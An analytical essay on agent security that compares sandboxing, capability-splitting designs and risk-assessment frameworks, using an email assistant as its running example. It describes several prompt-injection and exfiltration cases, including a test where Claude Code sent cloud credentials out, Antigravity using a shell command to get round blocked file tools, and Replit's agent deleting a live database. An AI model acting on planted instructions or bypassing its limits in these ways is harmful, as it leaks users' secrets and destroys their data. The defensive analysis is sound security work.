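Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox that restricts only files or only the network can fail at both. If network access is unrestricted, a hijacked agent can send out any secret it can read, such as the keys to a company's servers. If file access is unrestricted, the agent can regain network access by changing a script that the user later runs outside the sandbox, such as a Git hook.

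Default settings may restrict one capability more than another. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write only to the current folder but can read almost the whole computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The network block is therefore the main safeguard against secrets leaving the computer. A team that adds a site to the allowlist should also check which folders the agent can read, in case the site accepts uploads.

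In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an agent that could both read sensitive files and send data out. The researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters on web pages and documents would not have checked the prompt because it came from the user, and the agent seemed to have no untrusted input. Blocking either access to the password file or the outgoing connection would have prevented the theft.

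### How code execution and computer use bring in other capabilities

An agent that can run code can use a short Python script to read files, query a database, contact a website or send an email. If a developer declares only Code Execution, ARC's printed register supplies two risks, both about bad code. It doesn't supply the four file risks or the two internet risks, although the agent may be able to cause all six.

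An agent can use one tool to get around a limit on another, as Google's coding agent Antigravity did. By default, its file tools could not open certain files, including one that held passwords. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a hostile web page contained instructions to retrieve those passwords. When its file tools were blocked, the agent read the file with a shell command.

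Computer use also gives an agent several capabilities at once. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can open a browser, a file manager or an email program, often with the user already logged in. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't contain this activity. Claude works on the user's real desktop and asks permission for each application.

Developers should therefore assume that an agent with Code Execution or Computer Use also has file and internet access, and remove those capabilities from the profile only after showing that a sandbox blocks them. This assumption would lengthen many risk lists, but a team could shorten its list by building the sandbox.

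ARC has a Level 0 control that blocks network access for agent-written code by default. This helps when an agent holds several capabilities, because it separates the ability to read data from the ability to send it. But the control doesn't specify which files the isolated environment may contain. It also allows exceptions, because the block is only a default, and each exception should trigger a new assessment.

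The block also leaves a larger gap because it covers the code but not the agent's other tools. A program with no network connection can read a contract and return the text to the model, which can then put it in a web search. Notion's agent had this kind of weakness in September 2025. Hidden text in a PDF could make the agent gather a company's client list and send it to an attacker through the search tool.

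### Ways to split the powers

The capabilities can be split between two agents, so that one reads the web and has no private data, while the other holds the data and never sees a web page. This works only if little can pass between them. If the web agent sends a free-text summary, the summary can include an instruction from a web page. Anthropic warns that the receiving agent may trust such a summary more than the original page because it came from another agent. A fixed format is safer, such as a price and a supplier's name from an approved list.

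*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested protections for such systems: signing messages, cleaning text as it passes between agents, restricting permissions and monitoring for anomalies. Together they reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2% and added about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

An agent can start with web access and lose it before it opens anything private, which Meta calls a one-way switch. Any planted instruction stays in the model's input, but the agent can no longer send data out. The switch must also disable changes to important records, since the instruction could still make the agent corrupt them. It must cover links and images in the final answer too, or the agent could leak data through them, as Copilot did. Meta gives no test results for this design, but the design suits a job with two clear phases, such as reading about a market and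 then comparing it with internal sales.

**Data-flow tracking.** Like CaMeL, a system called FIDES tracks where data came from and checks it before every action. One label shows whether the data is trustworthy, and another shows who may see it. FIDES could let an agent email a confidential figure to a colleague but stop the agent from sending it to an address that came from a web page. The reason for tracking data this way, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), is that harm can come from what influenced an action, even if the content looks innocent.

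Labels can spread too far, a problem known as label creep. Once the model that plans the work has read an untrusted page, that page may influence all its later decisions. If the software marks all those decisions as untrusted, the agent soon can't do anything. CaMeL avoids this by fixing the plan before any model reads outside text, but then the plan can't change in response to that text.

*Trident* (2026) tries to solve this with three models. A planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools, and answers the planner's questions in fixed forms such as yes or no. A third writes the security rules from the user's request and never sees the untrusted text. Ordinary software checks every step.

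The software also measures how much information reaches the planner, in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so three such answers can lead the agent to at most eight (2³) courses of action. If an organisation sets the limit at zero bits, an attacker can't influence the plan. The Trident paper proves these bounds, and the proofs were checked by computer.

### What splitting costs in completed tasks

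Trident's creators compared several designs on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks such as dealing with the requests in a caterer's email. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted text, and the attack is inside that text. The table shows the results under attack, with every request for approval granted:

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
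|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| **CaMeL** | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| **FIDES** | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| **FIDES with approvals** | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| **Trident** | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stop almost every attack but complete less than a tenth of the tasks. They do better when the agent can plan in advance. In the Trident paper's tests, CaMeL completed 46% to 51% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, where the plan depends on outside data in only 20 of the 97 tasks. The CaMeL paper reported 77% on AgentDojo. The Trident paper's results come from its own runs of the rival systems, with different models, so they may not show those systems at their best.

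The Trident evaluation also used older models on purpose, because newer ones resist the attacks in these benchmarks. Even without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack on AgentDojo and completed 86.8% of the tasks, compared with 82.4% under Trident. With a model like that, the main reason to use Trident is to guard against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. On AgentDojo, Trident cost nearly three times as much per task as the undefended agent with Sonnet 4.5, and ten times as much with GPT-4.1.

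Trident's low attack rates depend partly on what users approve. If users reject every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeds. But most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse a dangerous command, so the rates in the table, which assume that users approve everything, are probably closer to what would happen in a busy office. The limits on influence in the main tests were also so high that they never took effect, so the results don't show how many tasks Trident would complete with a tight limit.

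Simpler protections can work well if a team combines the right ones. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested combinations of existing defences. With one pair, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks. Four defences together stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. Pairs that combined a text defence with a limit on actions let through 1.7% of attacks on average, compared with 7.1% for pairs that only filtered or rewrote text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that delimiters, a Level 0 control in ARC, preserve usefulness but add almost no security.

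An organisation can use these results to choose a design that suits the agent's task. CaMeL's approach would have few drawbacks for an agent that pays known suppliers from a fixed list. An agent that handles whatever arrives in an inbox needs a design like Trident's, or strict limits on whom it can contact and pay.

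## What else could controls be chosen by?

Instead of choosing controls by an agent's capabilities, an organisation can choose them by how independently the agent works, which attacks it faces, how much harm its failure would do, or a score that combines several such factors. Most of the published methods are voluntary guidance from vendors and industry groups, but US federal agencies must rate systems by potential harm.

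To compare the methods, suppose a company gives an employee, Mei, an email assistant. It reads her inbox, searches the web, and opens and edits files on her department's shared drive, which holds supplier contracts. It works only when she asks and remembers earlier sessions. Mei must approve each email before it is sent, but the assistant searches the web and edits files without her approval. It could ruin a contract by misreading a request. An attacker could also email Mei a hidden instruction that makes the assistant find a contract and leak its price by putting it in a web address.

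### By how independently the agent works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts agents into four scopes. It published the scheme on its security blog on 21 November 2025, according to AWS News' *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025). AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* illustrates the scopes with an agent that schedules meetings:

| Scope | What the agent can do | Scheduling example |
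|---|---|---|
| **1: No agency** | Read and recommend, following fixed steps | Finds free times but can't book a meeting |
| **2: Prescribed agency** | Prepare changes that a person must approve | Suggests a time and waits for approval before inviting anyone |
| **3: Supervised agency** | Act within set limits once a person has started it | Picks a time and sends the invitations |
| **4: Full agency** | Start its own work and run continuously | Reads in the meeting notes that people agreed to meet again, then books it |

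AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, a post for public bodies and regulated companies, gives a test for telling scope 2 from scope 3. If the agent can change anything without a person approving that specific change, it belongs in scope 3 or higher. Mei's assistant edits files without asking, so it is in scope 3 even though she approves every email.

AWS calls for tighter controls in six areas as the scope rises: identity, stored data and memory, logging, guardrails and isolation, limits on what the agent may do, and coordination of tools and other agents. In scopes 1 and 2, for example, an agent should be able to read its memory but not rewrite it, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant a lasting instruction. A scope 4 agent that can write to its memory needs expiry dates, separation between sessions, checks for tampering and continuous monitoring. For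 regulated organisations, AWS also calls for two kinds of log, one of what the agent did and one of the prompt and reasoning that led to it.

The best argument for this approach is that unattended agents need protections that supervised ones may not. If an agent starts work at 3 a.m., software has to detect strange behaviour and stop it. The scopes are also quick to apply, and they reflect a change that an ARC capability profile would not show. If an update let Mei's assistant start work by itself when an email arrived, the assistant would move from scope 3 to scope 4 with the same capabilities.

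Scope 1 is the weak point because an agent can leak data without taking direct action, which is AWS's reason for considering the risk there limited. In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data just by reading files and displaying an answer. If the company stopped Mei's assistant from sending emails and editing files, the assistant would fit scope 1 most closely, but it could still leak a contract price through a web address.

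Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, also objects to the label "No Agency", because a read-only agent still decides where to look and what to combine, so it can gather private data that nobody meant it to collect. He further objects that AWS defines the range of permitted actions and the degree of independence separately, then puts both on a single scale. His example is a fraud detection agent that examines millions of transactions a day on its own initiative, as in scope 4. It can only flag them for staff and, as in scope 1, can't change anything.

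Huang proposes a grid with three levels of data access and three levels of independence. He scores reading as 1, writing as 2 and both as 3, then multiplies by 1, 2 or 3 for independence. The grid is an improvement, but the scoring contradicts his reasoning. He considers the fraud agent less risky than an agent that writes with approval, because the fraud agent can't change anything. Yet the fraud agent scores 3 (1 × 3), which calls for enhanced monitoring, while the writing agent scores 2 (2 × 1), which he considers acceptable with standard controls.

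Mei's assistant reads and writes with moderate independence, so it scores 6 on Huang's grid. For that score, Huang would require advanced security and approval from the organisation's leadership. Neither the grid nor the AWS scopes take into account who wrote the text an agent reads. A fraud agent that sees only a bank's own records and an assistant that opens strangers' emails both count as able to read.

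### By how people's reliance on the agent changes

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories go out of date because people's relationship with a system changes. They propose to track three dimensions: who really makes the decisions, how independently the system works, and who is accountable for the results. Oversight should change when a system crosses certain thresholds, such as these four:

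- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- Understanding how the system works is no longer enough, so the organisation has to check its results.
- The system's recommendations become decisions.
- Several systems start to behave as a group, so checking each one separately is no longer enough.

This approach is most useful when nothing in the software has changed. Engin and Hand describe medical tools that start out advisory, but that doctors come to trust so much that they rarely overrule them. Mei might rewrite half of her assistant's drafts in January and approve nearly all of them unread by June. The assistant's AWS scope and ARC profile would stay the same, although she would no longer be checking much.

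Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but object that it depends on measuring the dimensions accurately and setting the right thresholds, both of which are hard. Engin and Hand reply that governments rely on constructed measures such as GDP, and that lenders score borrowers and adjust their cut-offs as the economy changes. They acknowledge that developing validated measures for AI will take extensive research.

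The comparison with lending offers limited reassurance, because a lender can check its scores against thousands of repaid and unpaid loans, while a company with one email assistant has very little to check against. The measures are also ambiguous. If Mei changes fewer drafts, the assistant may have improved or she may have stopped reading them.

For now, the dimensions work better as a reason to review an agent than as a way to choose its controls. Engin and Hand suggest something similar, in which fixed categories, such as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, would set the basic requirements and the dimensions would help adjust oversight within those categories. Their paper is an academic proposal and reports no trial.

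### By the attacks it faces

OWASP, a nonprofit community that writes security guides, starts from the ways an attacker could exploit an agent. Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats and the mitigations for each. A team finds the relevant threats by answering six questions:

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | Mei's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the agent decide its own steps?** | Manipulated goals, misaligned or deceptive behaviour, untraceable actions | Yes |
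| **Does it rely on stored memory?** | Poisoned memory, false information that builds on itself | Yes |
| **Does it use tools or outside systems?** | Tool misuse, excessive privileges, overload, harmful code, abuse of agent protocols, compromised suppliers | Yes |
| **Does it rely on authentication?** | Impersonation of users or agents | Yes |
| **Does it need people to work with it?** | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulated users | Yes |
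| **Does it consist of several agents?** | Poisoned messages, rogue agents, attacks on the trust between agents | No |

Mei's assistant faces 14 of the 17 threats. OWASP groups the mitigations into six playbooks, each with measures for prevention, response and detection. For tools, the preventive measures include strict access rules, isolated environments and permissions that expire after use.

The main strength of this method is that it covers attacks that combine several abilities. ARC's register does not list such attacks. OWASP analyzes a similar system, a company assistant connected to email, files and a calendar. In one attack, hidden instructions make the assistant search for sensitive data and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation.

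In another, the assistant gives the user a supplier's payment details but replaces the bank account with the attacker's, and the user then makes the transfer. An ARC profile for Mei's assistant would not include Business Transactions, because the assistant can't pay anyone, so a team could easily overlook this fraud. Requiring approval for outgoing emails would not stop it.

However, the questions do little to shorten the list. Nearly every agent plans its own steps and uses tools, and those two traits alone bring in nine threats. OWASP's example includes only 11 threats. It leaves out overload, false information that builds on itself, and overwhelmed reviewers, though answering the questions would probably add all three. OWASP gives no scores or priority levels, so a small team has to decide for itself which of the many mitigations to build first.

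Accidents are also hard to fit into a list of attacks. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, and OWASP classes this as a supply chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts something the agent depends on. But OWASP attributes the deletion to poor separation between test and live systems, tools without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. A team trying to prevent accidents would be unlikely to look under supply chain attacks.

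Khoo and colleagues object that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training and that its controls depend heavily on human oversight. OWASP tried to make it simpler by not following a formal method, since such methods can deter newcomers. Any developer could answer the six questions, but the mitigations are harder to apply. For example, a developer can't "detect command chaining that circumvents security policies" without knowing what such a chain looks like. The objection about human oversight is less convincing for version 1.1, which relies heavily on sandboxes, access limits and automated monitoring.

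The guide is voluntary. OWASP (2025) describes its agent guides as community-driven work, with reviewers from companies and research institutes.

### By the harm a failure would do

US federal agencies choose security controls by the harm that a failure would cause. Under FIPS 199, a standard from 2004, an agency considers three kinds of failure. A loss of confidentiality means that the wrong people see information, a loss of integrity means that someone changes or destroys it improperly, and a loss of availability means that people can't use it when they need it. The agency rates each one low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm. The highest rating sets the level for the whole system:

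system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The agency then starts from the matching list of controls, called a baseline, in SP 800-53B. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes both documents.

Suppose Mei's company rates the harm from a leak of its contracts or a wrong edit as moderate, and the harm from an outage as low. The assistant then needs the moderate baseline. If someone adds a folder about a secret merger that would be catastrophic to leak, the whole system moves to the high baseline. That baseline also includes stricter measures to keep a system running, even though Mei could manage without her assistant for a week.

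The rule is strict because the three kinds of failure are connected. For example, an attacker who can change a system's settings may be able to open its confidential files. If the rule requires more controls than a system needs, the organisation can tailor them, which means adding, removing or adjusting controls for documented reasons. Mei's company could drop the extra availability controls this way.

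The rating doesn't depend on likelihood, so a team can't avoid the baseline by calling an attack improbable, as it can under some of ARC's thresholds. The organisation can also use the same catalogue for its ordinary software. The catalogue fills two of the gaps in ARC's register, with one control to prevent exfiltration and another for separate test environments. NIST (2026) includes both in an outline for a different kind of AI system.

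However, the ratings don't reflect how an agent works. A contracts database and an assistant that reads those contracts alongside strangers' emails could get the same ratings, and so the same baseline, even though only the assistant can follow instructions in an email. NIST plans to address such differences with overlays, sets of controls and guidance that adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system.

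NIST published a concept paper for its AI overlays in August 2025. One of the paper's example agents resembles Mei's assistant. ExecutiveGov describes the example as an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. As of January 2026, NIST planned to cover single agents and groups of agents in NISTIR 8605D, the last of five documents, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

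The agent overlay is still only a plan. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its "proposed use cases" but has no draft for either. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two documents by the end of June 2026, but the page still has only the January outline, which covers AI that makes predictions. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

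That outline assumes that every AI system has a moderate impact and that the organisation already uses the moderate baseline. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption. If it keeps the assumption for agents, an organisation with a high-impact agent will have to work out the additional controls itself.

Federal agencies must use FIPS 199, except for their national security systems. Private companies can choose to use the baselines, and the overlays are guidance.

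### By a combined score

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, takes a worst-case view but also considers what the agent can do. A council of chief information security officers in its AI Safety Initiative developed the method, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a press release from November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) gives the formula:

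system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval. Permission is what it can read, change, run or delegate, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one failure. The total is supposed to help place the system in a low, medium or high tier. Each tier requires a larger share of the alliance's AI Controls Matrix than the tier below it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) says the matrix now has 247 control objectives in 18 areas.

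The best argument for the score is that a company can use it to compare very different products before buying them. The alliance also tells users to keep the four separate scores, because two products with the same total may need different improvements. For example, a buyer could ask one supplier to narrow its product's permissions and another to add approval steps.

The published version has basic errors, though. The text describes a five-point scale for each factor, but the key has only three points. The main example, an agent that can change access rules in a live system, has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. The alliance gives the total as 48, but the product is 54, and no four scores of 1, 2 or 3 multiply to 48. The figure of 48 also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview from two weeks earlier.

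The alliance gives no cut-off scores for the tiers either, only descriptions and examples, so reviewers can't look up which tier a total belongs to. They could also reach different totals for Mei's assistant. One reviewer might give it 2 for every factor, for a total of 16, because the company could manage without it, Mei approves its emails, and its access is limited. Another might give it 2 for criticality, but 3 for autonomy because it combines tools and remembers past sessions, 3 for permission because it sends emails as Mei, and 3 for impact because nobody can take back a leaked contract. That total would be 54, the same as for the agent that changes access rules.

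The factors also overlap. The alliance defines impact as the harm possible given the agent's permissions and autonomy, so those two factors can count twice. Criticality can instead make a score too low. An unimportant tool with full access to customer records could score 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, while an essential one with the same access would score 81, even though a thief would get the same records from either.

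One of the alliance's examples of low risk is a tightly sandboxed agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies, because the user would probably notice a major mistake. The user may notice a badly written draft but miss a hidden instruction that leaks data. The example no longer applies if the agent can also search the web and open a shared drive.

### The email assistant under each method

ARC would give Mei's team 36 risks to score: 18 baseline risks and 18 from the assistant's capabilities, counting the six risks of generated text that the printed register lists in the wrong place. The table compares ARC with the other methods:

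| Method | Result for the assistant | Main requirements | What the team could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC** | 36 risks to score | If the risks score high enough: recoverable files, approval for sensitive messages, guardrails on web text | Leaks that combine file access with web access |
| **AWS scopes** | Scope 3 | Enforced limits, behaviour monitoring, detailed logs, a way to shut the agent off | Hostile text in emails, sensitivity of the contracts |
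| **Huang's grid** | 6 out of 9 | Approval for risky actions, advanced security, approval from leadership | Hostile text in emails |
| **Engin and Hand's dimensions** | Depends on how Mei uses it | Tracking how often she changes drafts, sampling its work, clear accountability | Specific controls against attacks or deletion |
| **OWASP threats** | 14 of 17 threats | Sandboxed tools, narrow permissions, memory checks, limits on links | Accidental edits, which mitigations to build first |
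| **NIST baselines** | Moderate | General access controls, logging, backups and incident response | Hidden instructions, until an agent overlay exists |
| **Cloud Security Alliance score** | 16 to 54 | Most or nearly all of the AI Controls Matrix, if the tier is medium or high | Which tier applies |

OWASP's method comes closest to describing the theft of the contract price. Someone applying Meta's Rule of Two would also spot the danger quickly, because the assistant reads strangers' text, holds private data and can send data out. For the accidentally ruined contract, ARC's file controls and NIST's backups are more useful than a list of attacks.

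### Does autonomy add risk of its own?

The AWS scopes depend largely on how independently an agent acts, while ARC's profile depends on what the agent can do. If two assistants can edit the same files, the worst possible edit is equally bad even if only one of them asks first. On this view, permissions should determine the controls, and autonomy is only a detail of how people use the system.

But autonomy can change how often an attacker gets to try. Mei's assistant works only when she asks, so a hostile email has no effect until she requests a summary. If the company let the assistant process every email on arrival, an attacker could try 100 different versions overnight. If each independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the assistant's permissions hadn't changed.

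Autonomy therefore adds risk, and more independent agents should have stricter monitoring, hourly limits on their actions, and a way to stop them. That doesn't justify giving less independent agents wider permissions. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse a dangerous command, so an approval step is a weak reason to let an assistant open every folder.

AWS partly agrees. It recommends fixed limits on the agent's tools, operations and data, enforced outside the agent, because nobody can bypass those by manipulating the model. But it also uses the scopes to decide how rigorous the limits should be. For limits on outgoing data, the sensitivity of what the agent can read would be a better guide, since an agent in scope 1 can leak a contract as easily as one in scope 4.

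### Should a harmless setting lower the requirements?

Suppose the company also gives the same assistant to its party-planning committee. The AWS test puts both assistants in scope 3. Under ARC or NIST's baselines, the committee's assistant would probably need fewer controls, because a leaked party budget does little harm. That is sensible because, as Engin and Hand point out, the same model can be harmless in creative writing but need strict oversight in medical diagnosis.

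A team using a NIST baseline starts with a full list of controls and has to justify removing any of them, while a team using ARC starts with a list of risks and needs a control only if the risk scores high enough. Careful teams might end up with the same controls either way, but a careless team that forgets to tailor a NIST baseline keeps some controls it doesn't need, while one that scores a risk too low under ARC misses controls it does need. NIST's starting point is therefore safer, although it means more work for small, harmless systems.

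The setting an agent works in can also change without anyone modifying the agent. If someone saves the payroll in the party committee's folder, the committee's assistant can read everyone's salary. An organisation should therefore relax controls only under conditions it can enforce or monitor. For example, it could give the assistant an account that can open only one folder, and scan that folder for personal data.

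### Who has to be able to use the method?

The methods also differ in what their users need to know. Almost anyone can apply the AWS test, because they only need to know which actions require approval. ARC relies on developers to describe their systems and a central team to check them. OWASP writes for people who build and defend agents, including security professionals, and the Cloud Security Alliance writes for security leaders and purchasing teams. NIST's overlays are designed for organisations that already run a cybersecurity programme, which many small firms don't.

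Controls can be complicated even when the classification is simple. A manager can put Mei's assistant in scope 3 within minutes, but someone still has to set up the behaviour monitoring that AWS recommends. Khoo and colleagues' objection to threat modelling therefore applies to the other methods too, but later, when the controls are set up.

Organisations can divide the work so that not every developer needs security training. The developer would list the assistant's tools, permissions and approval steps in plain language. A security specialist would then study only the agents that combine outside text with private data or powerful actions. For Mei's assistant, the specialist could put a fake contract on the drive, send her an email containing a hidden instruction to leak the contract's price, and check whether the price reaches a web server the company controls.
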